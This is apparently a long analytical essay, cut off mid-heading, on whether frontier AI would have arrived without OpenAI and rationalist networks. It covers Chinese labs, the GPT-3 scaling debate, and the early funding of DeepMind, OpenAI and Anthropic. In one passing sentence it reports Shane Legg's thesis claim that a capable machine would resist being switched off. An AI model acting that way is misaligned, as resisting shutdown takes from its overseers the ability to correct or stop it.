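Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be fast, meaning it would have built a large language model by itself within two years, or slow, meaning it would have taken a decade. Then OpenAI succeeds, and the company copies it. A fast company might have a 90% chance of doing this, and a slow one 80%, because even a slow company can now see that the method works and that customers want the result. Seeing the company copy OpenAI should therefore raise the observer's estimate that it was fast only from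 50% to 53%.

The company's actions before the demonstration are more informative. If 30% of quick companies and 10% of slow ones would have bought a thousand GPUs with no product in mind, seeing such a purchase raises the chance that the company is quick from 50% to 75%. These percentages are invented, but the reasoning doesn't depend on their exact values. An action is good evidence only if one kind of company is much more likely to take it than the other.

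The labs therefore need sorting by date. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020 and released ChatGPT in November 2022.

| Lab | Before GPT-3 | Between GPT-3 and ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Deep learning in products, Deep Speech 2, the power law | A language model with more compute than GPT-3 | A chatbot, Ernie Bot |
| Huawei | The Ascend chip | PanGu-α | Later PanGu models |
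| High-Flyer and DeepSeek | 1,000 GPUs | 10,000 GPUs | V2, V3, R1, V4 |
| Alibaba | Deep learning for shopping and search | M6, a model for text and images | Qwen |
| Zhipu and the Beijing Academy | Academic research on language | Wu Dao, GLM-130B | Later GLM models |
| Moonshot | Not yet founded | Not yet founded | Kimi |

No lab in the table trained a language model anywhere near GPT-3's size before OpenAI did. The middle column is somewhat better evidence than the last, because in 2021 several Chinese groups thought very large models were worth building even though ChatGPT had not yet shown that the public would want such a thing. But the main doubt had been whether a model a hundred times bigger would be much better, and they had read about GPT-3, which removed that doubt.

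The last column is the longest and contains the most impressive work, but it is the weakest evidence of what would have happened without OpenAI. Its entries also aren't independent of one another. Lily Yu told Liang in 2024 that most Chinese companies had simply copied the structure of Meta's Llama, and Meta had built on OpenAI's and DeepMind's work. Liang said the Chinese technology world had treated scaling, like Moore's law, as something that falls from the sky, although generations of researchers elsewhere had worked to produce it.

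A lack of chips, rather than ideas, plausibly explains much of why Chinese labs trail today. America began restricting sales of the best AI chips to China in October 2022, and Liang said in 2024 that the bans, not money, were DeepSeek's problem. The present gap is therefore weak evidence about whether Chinese researchers could lead. But the restrictions can't explain the years before, when Baidu and Alibaba could buy as many Nvidia chips as they could afford. Liang attributed the tendency to follow to a lack of confidence. He said that even after ChatGPT appeared, Chinese investors and large companies thought the gap was too wide and chose to work on applications.

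That leaves the first column, where Baidu and High-Flyer stand out. Baidu shows that a company could discover the benefits of scale while trying to sell a better product, under a chief scientist who thought AI risk was a distraction. It also shows that a company can fail to use such a discovery, because Baidu trained no language model to rival GPT-3 until after OpenAI had built GPT-3.

High-Flyer shows that someone outside both the rationalist network and the technology giants would pay for a large cluster without a business plan. Without GPT-3, Liang would still have had his first thousand GPUs, growing profits and a wish to build AGI. A thousand GPUs of that time could probably have trained a model of GPT-3's size in several months. But he had spent years trying many uses for AI, and nothing he is known to have done before 2020 suggests he would have chosen to train a large language model.

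## Whether anyone else would have trained a model like GPT-3

Before GPT-3, no Chinese lab had trained a language model that used anywhere near as many parameters for each word. Neither had Google, Microsoft or Facebook, though all three could have afforded to. People who followed the field closely in 2020 disagreed about why the big companies had held back and how long they would have taken if OpenAI had never tried.

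### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer". Pre-training means training a model on a large amount of general data before adapting it to a particular task. In June 2018, Alec Radford and three colleagues at OpenAI, including Sutskever, published what people now call GPT-1. They had trained a transformer with 117 million parameters to predict the next word in about 7,000 unpublished books, which took a month on eight GPUs. They then trained it a little further on each of 12 language tests, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, and it set records on nine.

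Pre-training would clearly have arrived without Radford, because other researchers had much the same idea. Andrew Dai and Quoc Le at Google pre-trained a recurrent network as a language model in 2015. In January 2018, Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder published ULMFiT, which was pre-trained on Wikipedia. With 100 labelled examples, it could learn to classify texts about as well as a network without pre-training could with 100 times as many. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle published ELMo, another pre-trained network, a few weeks later, and Google published BERT four months after GPT-1.

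GPT-2, from February 2019, had nearly the same design but 1.5 billion parameters, and it learned from web pages. It wrote convincing paragraphs and could attempt tasks nobody had trained it for. For example, if a user put "TL;DR:" (internet slang for a summary) after an article, GPT-2 would summarise it, though not very well.

In May 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. Training it took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) put the cost at roughly $5 million, and some later estimates are higher.

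GPT-3's most surprising ability was learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, the text that a user gives it. If the prompt pairs "dog" with "chien" and "sea" with "mer", then ends with "bread", GPT-3 continues with "pain", the French word for bread. It picks up the task from the two examples, without any change to its parameters. The same method worked for unscrambling anagrams and for simple arithmetic. After a few worked examples, GPT-3 could reliably add two-digit numbers. A smaller version with 13 billion parameters got only about half of such sums right, so a company with a model of that size would have seen little sign that a larger one could do them reliably.

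### Why a small gain in prediction might matter

OpenAI's scaling laws predicted only that a bigger model would be somewhat better at guessing the next word. Branwen explains why better guessing might bring other abilities. He measures a model's error in bits per character, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. A program with no information about text has an error of 8 bits. Learning which letters are common reduces this to about 5, and learning words reduces it to 3 or 4. Once the error is between 1 and 2, a model can write a few sentences that sound human. People's error is about 0.7.

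Much of what we would call understanding affects only the end of this range. In one of Branwen's examples, a 73-character sentence says that Janelle ate ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that guesses between "he" and "she" loses one bit on that word, compared with one that has learned that Janelle is a woman's name. Averaged over the sentence, that is about 0.014 bits per character. A model could therefore learn how pronouns work, or that ice cream doesn't melt in a freezer, while its average error hardly changed.

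Branwen did not find this argument convincing before GPT-3. He thought a model might need more text than exists, or might spend all its capacity on memorising facts. He expected OpenAI's next model to have about 100 billion parameters, and he took the results of other large models, including Google's T5 and Microsoft's Turing-NLG, as a sign that the gains were starting to shrink. Branwen had these doubts despite his enthusiasm for scaling, so the scepticism at Google and Facebook was not unreasonable.

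### The argument on LessWrong

In July 2020, a post on LessWrong predicted that GPT-3 would lead within months to projects a hundred times larger. A reader asked why Google, which had invented the transformer, hadn't already trained such a model in secret. Branwen replied in a long comment, most of which he also used in *The Scaling Hypothesis*.

He thought OpenAI's rivals had the chips, the budgets and the people but lacked "the courage of their convictions". He considered Google Brain too practical to spend millions on a speculative idea about intelligence. It did build enormous mixture-of-experts models, but mostly because it expected to use them in products such as Google Translate.

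DeepMind did want AGI, but Branwen believed it planned to get there by reproducing the brain's abilities one module at a time, with new algorithms for functions such as memory and exploration. It would spend money to scale up a method that had already solved a hard problem, as it had with Go. But Google's funding gave it time, and it saw no need to stake everything on one idea.

OpenAI had fewer staff than DeepMind and no backer as rich as Google, so it could not beat DeepMind using the same methods. It could win only if simple networks mostly needed to be bigger. If it bet on that and was wrong, it would lose little, because it would have come second anyway. This is ordinary reasoning for a small company with a powerful rival, and it doesn't depend on any belief about the dangers of AI.

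The compute figures support Branwen's claim that money was not the obstacle. GPT-3 took only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind had published in 2017. In January 2020 Google introduced a chatbot called Meena. *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022) gives its training compute as 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about a third of GPT-3's. Google had used all this compute to train a 2.6-billion-parameter model on online conversations.

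Another commenter accepted that OpenAI had a distinctive philosophy but thought it would matter only briefly. Companies could see that bigger models were better, and they did not need a theory of intelligence to justify spending less than $5 million. Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters almost as an afterthought. Microsoft seemed to have built Turing-NLG, with 17 billion parameters, mainly to try out DeepSpeed, its software for dividing training among many chips. As businesses found uses for such models, they would spend more on them. OpenAI could get ahead because scale was its main aim, but others would get there "one paper at a time", a difference of "at best a handful of years".

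Branwen answered that neural networks had been an obvious way to beat competitors at image recognition for years, yet companies ignored them until hardware was cheap enough for a graduate student to build AlexNet. He added that 86 days after the GPT-3 paper, nobody had announced a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every word, unlike a mixture of experts) even as large as Turing-NLG. The other commenter replied that people are rarely fanatical about a method that hasn't produced results, and that AI had produced plenty since AlexNet. A third participant compared Google to the traditional carmakers, which had known for 15 years that electric cars were the future but had still been slow to build them.

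The two main opponents agreed more than their tone suggests. Branwen's opponent argued that OpenAI was replaceable but allowed that it might have brought a model like GPT-3 forward by several years. Branwen didn't dispute the "handful of years", but he said it was decisive for who would build AGI first and a large part of the time remaining for anyone who expected AGI soon. His opponent conceded that a different company might end up in control but doubted that the extra time would help safety research much.

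### Large models by date

Other labs have since published many models that help to test both positions. The last column of this table shows whether the lab had started work on the model before OpenAI published GPT-3. For several later models, this is inferred from the dates.

| Published | Model | Organisation | Parameters (billions) | Type | Begun before GPT-3 was public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
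| January 2017 | Mixture of experts | Google | 137 | Uses part at a time | Yes |
| June 2018 | GPT-1 | OpenAI | 0.1 | Dense | Yes |
| October 2018 | BERT | Google | 0.3 | Dense | Yes |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1.5 | Dense | Yes |
| September 2019 | Megatron-LM | Nvidia | 8.3 | Dense | Yes |
| October 2019 | T5 | Google | 11 | Dense | Yes |
| February 2020 | Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 17 | Dense | Yes |
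| **May 2020** | **GPT-3** | **OpenAI** | **175** | **Dense** | |
| June 2020 | GShard | Google | 600 | Uses part at a time | Yes |
| April 2021 | PanGu-α | Huawei and partners | 207 | Dense | No |
| May 2021 | HyperCLOVA | Naver | 204 | Dense | Probably not |
| August 2021 | Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 | Dense | Probably not |
| October 2021 | Megatron-Turing | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 | Dense | Probably not |
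| December 2021 | Gopher | DeepMind | 280 | Dense | Partly |
| April 2022 | PaLM | Google | 540 | Dense | Probably not |
| May 2022 | OPT | Meta | 175 | Dense | No |

The rows just above GPT-3 support Branwen's opponent. Nvidia, Google and Microsoft each set a new record for dense language models within about five months, and the record doubled in that time. Nvidia and Microsoft had reasons to build such models without believing in AGI, since Nvidia sells the chips they need and Microsoft wanted to show off its software. *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) covers 238 notable models and finds that growth in model size sped up from mid-2018, almost two years before GPT-3, going from about tenfold per decade to about eightfold a year.

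But OpenAI had contributed to this growth. Nvidia based Megatron-LM closely on GPT-2, as Cottier points out. The commenter who thought models were getting bigger without OpenAI was therefore describing a world in which OpenAI publishes GPT-2 and then stops. In that world, Nvidia and Microsoft have a recent model to enlarge and a reason to think people will notice the result. If OpenAI had never existed, they would have had BERT instead, which was not designed to generate text.

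GShard is a better example of growth that didn't depend on GPT-3. It came out only a month after GPT-3, too soon to be a response, and had more than three times as many parameters. Google built it to translate 100 languages into English. Branwen set it aside because the parameter count of a mixture-of-experts model exaggerates its power. His opponent thought this was too dismissive. GShard shows that Google would build an enormous model for a commercial purpose, but this one could only translate, so nobody could have discovered from it that a large model learns new tasks from a prompt.

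### A gap in the sizes

GPT-3 had about ten times as many parameters as the largest dense language model before it. Villalobos and colleagues found only about four jumps of that size in the history of language models, and just one other since 2010. They also found that hardly any notable model published up to 2022 had between 20 and 70 billion parameters. When they simulated steady growth with random variation, a gap that wide among language models appeared only about 2% of the time.

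This gap is some evidence against the claim that companies were making models larger gradually, one paper at a time. If they had been, some of them should have built models with 30 or 50 billion parameters. Instead, most labs either stayed below 20 billion or went straight past 70 billion. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that labs wanted to outdo GPT-3 and so had no use for a medium-sized model. If so, the big models of 2021 were mostly responses to OpenAI.

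Villalobos and colleagues also suggest a technical reason, though they are not very confident in either explanation. With the hardware of the time, a single machine with 8 or 16 GPUs could train a model of up to about 20 billion parameters. A larger model had to be spread over several machines, which meant rewriting much of the code. Once a lab had done this, it might as well build something much bigger. Villalobos and colleagues doubt that the extra work was decisive, since the engineers they contacted did not mention it as a major factor. To the extent that it was an obstacle, it would have slowed down a company that only wanted a slightly better model than last year's. The first step beyond 20 billion parameters would have taken an unusual amount of work, with no GPT-3 to show that it was worthwhile.

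### What the publication dates hide

Labs often finish a model long before they announce it. On 26 October 2020, 152 days after the GPT-3 paper, Branwen updated his essay to note that no model had come near GPT-3. DeepMind began training Gopher the following month and finished in December, after 920 hours of training, but didn't announce the model for another year. According to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a rival therefore had a better model than GPT-3 seven months after OpenAI published it.

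This was much faster than Branwen had predicted. He had written that OpenAI's rivals were too set in their ways to admit their mistake before it was too late, and that GPT-3 was unlikely to change many organisations' research philosophies. Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he listed DeepMind and Google Brain among the labs now prioritising scale. He was right about what had held them back, but they changed their approach once they had seen the evidence.

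The post that began the discussion made the opposite mistake. Nine months later its author called it "pretty shrill" and admitted that persuading people with large budgets had been much harder than expected. The GPT-3 paper attracted little attention until July 2020, when people with early access began sharing code that the model had written. Its scores on standard tests had given little idea of what it could do. If Google had trained such a model privately, its managers might have looked at the same modest scores and moved on.

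DeepMind was the first rival lab to move toward a model like GPT-3, but it did so partly because of a safety researcher from OpenAI, so its Gopher model is little evidence of what would have happened without either OpenAI or worries about AGI. The researcher, Geoffrey Irving, joined DeepMind in October 2019. He told Cottier that colleagues had started enlarging language models soon afterwards, and that GPT-3 then "did add an organizational push". He didn't make clear whether that push came from inside knowledge of GPT-3, the paper or the later publicity. Ngo says DeepMind became serious about large language models only after Irving arrived. The early work was also meant to test ideas for keeping AI under human control, including methods in which AI systems help people to check one another's answers.

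OpenAI's lead was probably longer than the gap between publication dates. A senior OpenAI employee told the researcher Toby Shevlane that GPT-3 "existed for a long time before the paper came out". Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training it in October 2019, at about the time Google published T5. The employee said that delaying the paper was one thing OpenAI could do about the risks of AGI, though a delay of months didn't really count. Waiting was also nerve-racking, the employee said, because another lab might publish first. Worry about AGI therefore delayed the announcement of GPT-3, even if it had earlier helped lead to the model's creation.

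As far as the public record shows, nobody else was close to training a model like GPT-3, though OpenAI staff who feared being beaten presumably thought someone might be. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who worked on language models, said that Google clearly had the resources before OpenAI did and that somebody would inevitably have reached the same scale. She couldn't say when, or whether Google would have treated it as a priority.

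For smaller groups, money did matter. EleutherAI, a collective of volunteers, was determined to copy GPT-3. A cloud company lent it GPUs for free, but too few, and in February 2022 it released a model with 20 billion parameters instead. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, had raised only about $35 million when it announced a model slightly larger than GPT-3. It was willing to risk a good part of that money because by 2021 GPT-3 had shown what such a model could do. Before GPT-3, a lab needed both the money and a willingness to spend it on an unproven idea, and Cottier concludes that this willingness was probably the main reason OpenAI built such a model before Google.

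### How far the bet was rationalist

Three people did most to make that bet, and they came to it by different routes.

Ilya Sutskever had believed in large networks since his work with Hinton. He has said that by the time of AlexNet the ideas existed, but the field was short of data, compute and the conviction that putting them together would work. He could have come to this belief without reading LessWrong.

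Alec Radford seems to have been following up on a technical finding. In 2017 he and two colleagues trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They found that one of its nodes tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, although they hadn't trained it to do this. This suggested that a network might learn much more from predicting more varied text, and the transformer made that easier to try.

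Dario Amodei, who led the GPT-3 project, is the one with a clear link to the rationalists. His worries about safety help explain why OpenAI made such a large jump in scale, but he expected it to succeed because of what he had seen at Baidu and afterwards.

Christiano, who worked on safety at OpenAI in those years, denied in a LessWrong discussion in early 2023 that safety research was behind the underlying technology. He wrote that ordinary researchers working on language at Google had introduced the transformer, that generative pre-training was "a natural thing to do" with it, and that Radford's work on that had "no relationship to alignment". Christiano had a motive for saying this, since he was defending his own research against the charge that it had sped up AI, but the earlier work at Google and elsewhere supports his account. His remark is about the method, however, not the decision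 to make the model a hundred times bigger.

Branwen's list of early believers in scaling also suggests that the idea owed little to the rationalists. It consists of Moravec, Schmidhuber, Sutskever, Legg and Amodei, and doesn't include Yudkowsky. Moravec wrote in 1998 that AI would have to wait for powerful computers to become affordable, because nobody would let AI researchers use the best ones. Legg and Amodei had contact with rationalists, but both had other sources for their views. In the 2020 discussion, one LessWrong user complained that much AI safety work seemed designed for a hypothetical kind of AI. Another wondered what might have happened if a small group had spent the previous decade studying how to make larger versions of existing systems safe.

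Without the rationalist community, Sutskever, Radford and Amodei would still have had most of the beliefs that led to GPT-3, but they might not have worked together. Sutskever and Amodei both left Google Brain for OpenAI. If OpenAI had not existed, they could have stayed at Google, which had far more computing power, but they would have had to persuade colleagues who wanted better translation. Amodei met resistance to his plans even at OpenAI. They might have won the argument at Google a year or two later, with Meena's budget as a precedent, or they might have kept receiving only their share of the chips until cheaper hardware made the argument unnecessary.

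## Founders and early money at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

Sutskever and Amodei left Google Brain for OpenAI, so their move depended on OpenAI's founding. Its founders started it partly to stop DeepMind from building AGI first, and DeepMind found its first major investor through Yudkowsky. One way to judge how much the rationalists mattered at each step is to list what their contacts supplied, then ask who else could have supplied it and how soon. A substitute counts only if it didn't depend on the same contacts.

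### DeepMind's first £1.4 million

Hassabis and Legg met without help from rationalists. According to tianpan.co (2026), they met in 2009 at the Gatsby Unit, a research institute at University College London where Legg had a fellowship. Legg had already read Kurzweil and Yudkowsky, and he had ended his thesis the year before by warning that a sufficiently capable machine would resist being switched off, because it couldn't reach its goal afterwards. The third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, had no technical training and was the best friend of Hassabis's younger brother.

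The rationalists helped DeepMind's three founders find funding. Mallaby (2026) writes in *The Infinity Machine*, a biography of Hassabis, that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd", but Legg knew those people. According to a review of the book by millicosm, in *Book Review*, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Metz and colleagues report that Thiel and his venture capital firm invested £1.4 million, about $2.25 million at the time. Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers behind Skype, also invested early and advised the company. But he had come to worry about AI through Yudkowsky's writing, so he doesn't count as an alternative to Thiel who was independent of the rationalists.

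Another investor would have been hard to find in 2010, when few people took AGI seriously. Hassabis had also already run a games studio, Elixir, that failed. It had promised a political simulation with about a million individual citizens and thousands of factions, but after five years it released a game with one city and ten factions. It closed in 2005. DeepMind appealed to Thiel partly because he liked ideas that other people dismissed, which was unusual for an investor.

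On the other hand, £1.4 million is not much money for a technology company, and Hassabis was very persuasive. He had kept Elixir going for almost seven years on a plan that its engineers privately knew they couldn't carry out. DeepMind's later backers included Horizons Ventures, the investment firm of the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing, which had no connection to the rationalists. This is weak evidence that DeepMind could have raised its first money elsewhere, because a start-up that already has a famous investor finds the next one more easily.

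DeepMind also needed an unusual investor for only a short time. Thiel stopped investing by late 2012 because he thought AI had become too expensive and too mainstream, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong review of Mallaby's biography. By then Google and Facebook were both trying to buy the company. In early 2014 Google paid $650 million, almost 300 times what Thiel had first invested. Zuckerberg had offered the founders more. Metz and colleagues say he wouldn't accept their conditions, a ban on military use and an independent board to oversee any AGI. In Mallaby's account, Hassabis turned Zuckerberg down because Zuckerberg couldn't see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk also tried to buy DeepMind, but Google could more credibly promise enough compute.

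So the rationalists' contacts got DeepMind through about two years in which few other people would have funded it. Without those contacts, Hassabis and Legg might have gone on looking for money until the end of 2012, when large companies began competing for AI researchers. The two founders would then have had less to offer, since Page became interested after seeing a DeepMind program, partly funded by Thiel, that had taught itself to play Atari games. It seems reasonable to guess that DeepMind would have been delayed by two or three years. Google's own work on neural networks would have continued in the meantime.

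### Musk, by way of DeepMind

Thiel's investment also led to Hassabis meeting Musk, which matters more for OpenAI. They met about two years after the investment, at a conference that Thiel's fund had organised, and Hassabis later visited Musk at his rocket company, SpaceX. Over lunch, Musk explained that he wanted to settle Mars in case of disaster on Earth. Hassabis said the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there. Metz and colleagues report that Musk had not thought of this and was speechless. He soon invested in DeepMind to stay close to the technology. He then boasted about the investment to Page, which may have helped to interest Google.

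Musk therefore first took the danger seriously because of a man he had met through Thiel. Others reinforced his worry. In August 2014 he publicly recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In January 2015 he attended a conference in Puerto Rico organized by the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had helped to start. The conference brought AI researchers together with people who feared the technology, and Hassabis, Legg, Sutskever and Bostrom also attended. Soon afterwards Musk gave the institute $10 million for safety research.

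The conference made concern about AI more respectable among researchers, and it probably would not have happened in that form without the rationalists. But the conference doesn't explain why anyone wanted a new lab. Many of those present hoped for cooperation, and Hassabis wanted the best scientists to work on AGI in a single team. DeepMind's ethics board held its first meeting in August 2015, at SpaceX. Musk and Reid Hoffman, a founder of LinkedIn, attended. By the end of the year both were backing a rival. Mallaby writes that Hassabis believed they had used what they heard at the meeting to "double-cross him".

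### Altman's email

On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman, who was then running Y Combinator (YC), a company that funds and advises start-ups, emailed Musk. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the message, which came out in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman said he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that YC start a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a non-profit would hold the technology for the world and researchers would receive start-up-style pay. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

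A month later Altman sent Musk a plan. Seven to ten people would start work in a spare building in Mountain View, and safety would be "a first-class requirement". Five people would decide how to use the technology: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook and the main donor behind Open Philanthropy. Altman and Musk had also been working on a letter about regulating AI, which Altman proposed to hold back until the lab was under way. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

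Altman claimed that frontier AI would come anyway, and he used that claim to justify bringing it closer. His email shows that believing something is inevitable can help make it happen, because anyone who believes it has less reason to hold back. It doesn't show that frontier AI would in fact have come anyway.

The email is also good evidence about motive, since Altman wrote it privately, years before the lawsuit. He named Google, a company with famous AI researchers and enormous resources, but did not mention DeepMind. Musk, by contrast, wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news. He was later told, in a message among the trial exhibits published by Tech Emails, that his colleagues shared his concern that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship".

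### Musk's testimony

At the trial in April 2026, Musk told the jury that Page had called him a "speciesist" (spelled "specieist" in Fortune (2026)) for caring more about humans than about AI, and that OpenAI existed because of that insult. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* quotes him asking what the opposite of Google would be and answering, "An open-source non-profit."

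The dates don't fit this story well. Metz and colleagues, who spoke to two guests, place the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, but Musk had agreed to Altman's plan in June. Either he and Page had already fallen out over the subject, or the insult strengthened a decision Musk had mostly made. Musk also had a reason to tell the story this way, since he was accusing Altman of betraying a charitable mission and needed the jury to believe in that mission.

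The verdict doesn't help decide between these accounts. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that in May the jury took less than two hours to side with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk supported a for-profit company at the time and then sued too late. Musk said he would appeal.

Some other evidence supports a wider motive than fear of Hassabis. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), material filed before the trial described Altman and Musk agreeing to build AI more safely than the profit-driven companies of Page and Sergey Brin (Google) and Zuckerberg (Facebook).

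### Staff who took pay cuts

OpenAI's first researchers gave up a lot of money to join. Their initial offers were $175,000 a year, and the company added $100,000 the day after the launch because Altman had heard that DeepMind was about to make them large counteroffers. Facebook's lab had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million a year. Google was trying hard to keep Sutskever, and Musk had to be reassured that he had accepted OpenAI's offer.

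A purely commercial start-up would have struggled to hire these people so cheaply. OpenAI's mission attracted them, and part of that mission came from worries that the rationalists had spread. But the part that OpenAI advertised most, giving AI to everyone, was not a rationalist idea. The rationalist blog Slate Star Codex attacked it within a week of the launch, in an essay arguing that an open lab could hand a dangerous system to anyone with enough hardware. Musk forwarded a message about the essay to his colleagues, and Sutskever replied that it would make sense to be less open as AI got closer, but that sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime.

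If nobody had been talking about the risks of AGI, Altman and Musk would have needed another cause to attract recruits. Distrust of Google might have been enough. Many researchers would like their work to belong to the public, whatever they think about the risk of extinction, though it is hard to say how many would have taken an 80% pay cut to make that happen.

### Where OpenAI's money came from

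When Greg Brockman, another founder, planned to announce $100 million in funding, Musk objected that this would sound hopeless next to Google and Facebook. OpenAI announced $1 billion in pledges instead, but received far less. Fortune (2024), citing OpenAI's figures, reports less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from all other donors. TechStory, citing tax filings, gives a total of $133.2 million through 2021.

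The clearest contribution from effective altruists came in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI. That was about 22% of everything the non-profit raised. Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that Open Philanthropy mainly wanted influence over safety and governance. OpenAI had originally asked only about money for safety research. The same page discloses that Amodei and Christiano advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

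The grant can't have been necessary for founding OpenAI, which was more than a year old by then. Moskovitz later said there was "effectively 0%" chance that OpenAI wouldn't have started without it. He thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round and turned to a for-profit structure sooner. Other donors might also have given more. Moskovitz paid for the grant and has an interest in this answer, but the dates support him on the founding.

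His answer is less convincing for the following two years. In emails that OpenAI (2024) published, Sutskever wanted in July 2017 to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 and estimated the cost at up to $18 million over the next year. One year of the grant would have covered more than half of that.

The $30 million grant might also have improved the chance of an impressive result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each large experiment costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing something that attracts a big investor. The chance of at least one success is then 74% with the full $135 million and 65% without the grant. In a case like this, the grant would help but not be decisive.

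OpenAI had possible substitutes for Open Philanthropy's money. In September 2016 Altman sent Musk draft terms under which Microsoft would supply $60 million of computing for $10 million, in return for help with Microsoft's cloud service. The $50 million discount was worth more than Open Philanthropy's whole grant. Three years later Microsoft invested $1 billion. Microsoft had no ties to the rationalists, and in 2016 it was interested in selling computing.

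Benjamin Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued at the time that OpenAI mostly gained approval from the grant, since it put a leading funder of AI safety publicly behind the company. By Hoffman's count, the grant was bigger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. His argument assumes that the money mattered little to OpenAI. That seemed more likely when people still believed in the billion dollars of pledges. But approval would have been harder to replace than money, because Microsoft could pay for GPUs, but effective altruists wouldn't have taken its support as a sign that OpenAI was a good place to work.

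Musk's own money is harder to classify because he was never a member of the rationalist community, but without that community he might not have met Hassabis and might have stayed focused on Mars. He contributed up to a third of the total, his name made the pledges believable, and he testified that only he could get Microsoft's chief executive on the phone.

### One introduction, two labs

A critic who credited the rationalists with both DeepMind and OpenAI would partly be counting the same introduction twice. The credit for DeepMind would rest on Yudkowsky leading its founders to Thiel, and the credit for OpenAI on its founders' fear of AI in the wrong hands. But Thiel's money kept DeepMind going, his fund's conference brought Hassabis to Musk, and fear of DeepMind then helped persuade Musk to pay for OpenAI.

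The same connection makes OpenAI a less reliable substitute for a missing DeepMind. To use made-up numbers, suppose that without the rationalists DeepMind had a 50% chance of existing by 2015, and that OpenAI had an 80% chance if DeepMind existed and a 30% chance if it didn't. OpenAI's overall chance is then 55%. Treating the labs as independent gives a 22.5% chance that both would be missing (50% of 45%), but the correct figure is 35% (50% of 70%). Whenever one lab's existence makes another's more likely, assuming independence understates the chance that both would be missing.

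One argument that the introduction mattered less is that Google would have provoked a rival even without DeepMind. Altman could have sent the same email if DeepMind had never existed, because Google already had Hinton and far more hardware than anybody else. In 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 GPUs and Facebook's lab had 15,000 to 20,000. DeepMind had to rent 5,000 from Brain for AlphaGo. Most of the computing power that worried OpenAI's founders belonged to Brain, which had developed without Yudkowsky's help.

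This reply is more convincing for Altman than for Musk. In 2015 Google Brain was improving speech recognition and translation, which doesn't frighten people into founding a non-profit. DeepMind was openly trying to build AGI with Google's money. Without DeepMind, Altman's case to Musk would have been weaker and Musk would have had less reason to listen to it.

A rival might then have come later, from inside Google. Aidan Gomez, one of the transformer's eight designers, helped found Cohere in 2019 to sell language models to businesses. Cohere shows that Google's research could produce a competitor with no worries about superintelligence. But it started after GPT-2, so even this example isn't free of OpenAI's influence. A lab like this would probably have appeared three or four years after OpenAI did, with customers to satisfy and less freedom to spend everything on one enormous model.

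Mallaby leans towards the view that an AI race was inevitable. His LessWrong reviewer isn't convinced, and points out that Musk and Altman started this one for reasons unrelated to China, which is the usual excuse for racing. The reviewer is right that personal grievances shaped the race between DeepMind and OpenAI. But the auction of Hinton's company had started a commercial race for researchers more than two years before Altman wrote to Musk, and OpenAI then changed what the competitors were trying to build.

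### Anthropic

Anthropic depended on these networks more openly than the other two labs did. Amodei and his colleagues disliked the commercial direction OpenAI took after Microsoft invested, and Metz and colleagues report that they tried to get the board to remove Altman before they left. About 15 of them started Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led its first funding round, which raised $124 million that May, and Moskovitz took part. Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led a second round of $580 million in April 2022, seven months before FTX collapsed. Ordinary investors could perhaps have replaced the first round within a year, since Cohere raised $125 million from them in early 2022. The second round would have been much harder to replace before ChatGPT. In 2023, after ChatGPT had succeeded, Amazon and Google together committed $6 billion to Anthropic.

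By the time Anthropic opened, OpenAI had published GPT-3, DeepMind had privately trained a better model, and Huawei was finishing one of similar size. Frontier AI would therefore exist without Anthropic, whose founders would probably have kept building large models at OpenAI or elsewhere. The networks that funded Anthropic added a competitor to a race that had already started. Another competitor can still speed up the race, but the effect shrinks as the field grows. Anthropic joined several companies that were already competing, so its entry probably had less effect than that of OpenAI, which gave DeepMind its first serious competitor in the pursuit of AGI.

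## Whether safety researchers' work set off the chatbot race

People worried about AI risk helped to found and fund labs, and they also developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique used to train ChatGPT. RLHF adjusts a model toward outputs that people rate highly. If ChatGPT needed RLHF, and nobody else would have had it ready by late 2022, then the researchers who developed it helped to start the race to release chatbots.

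### How RLHF works

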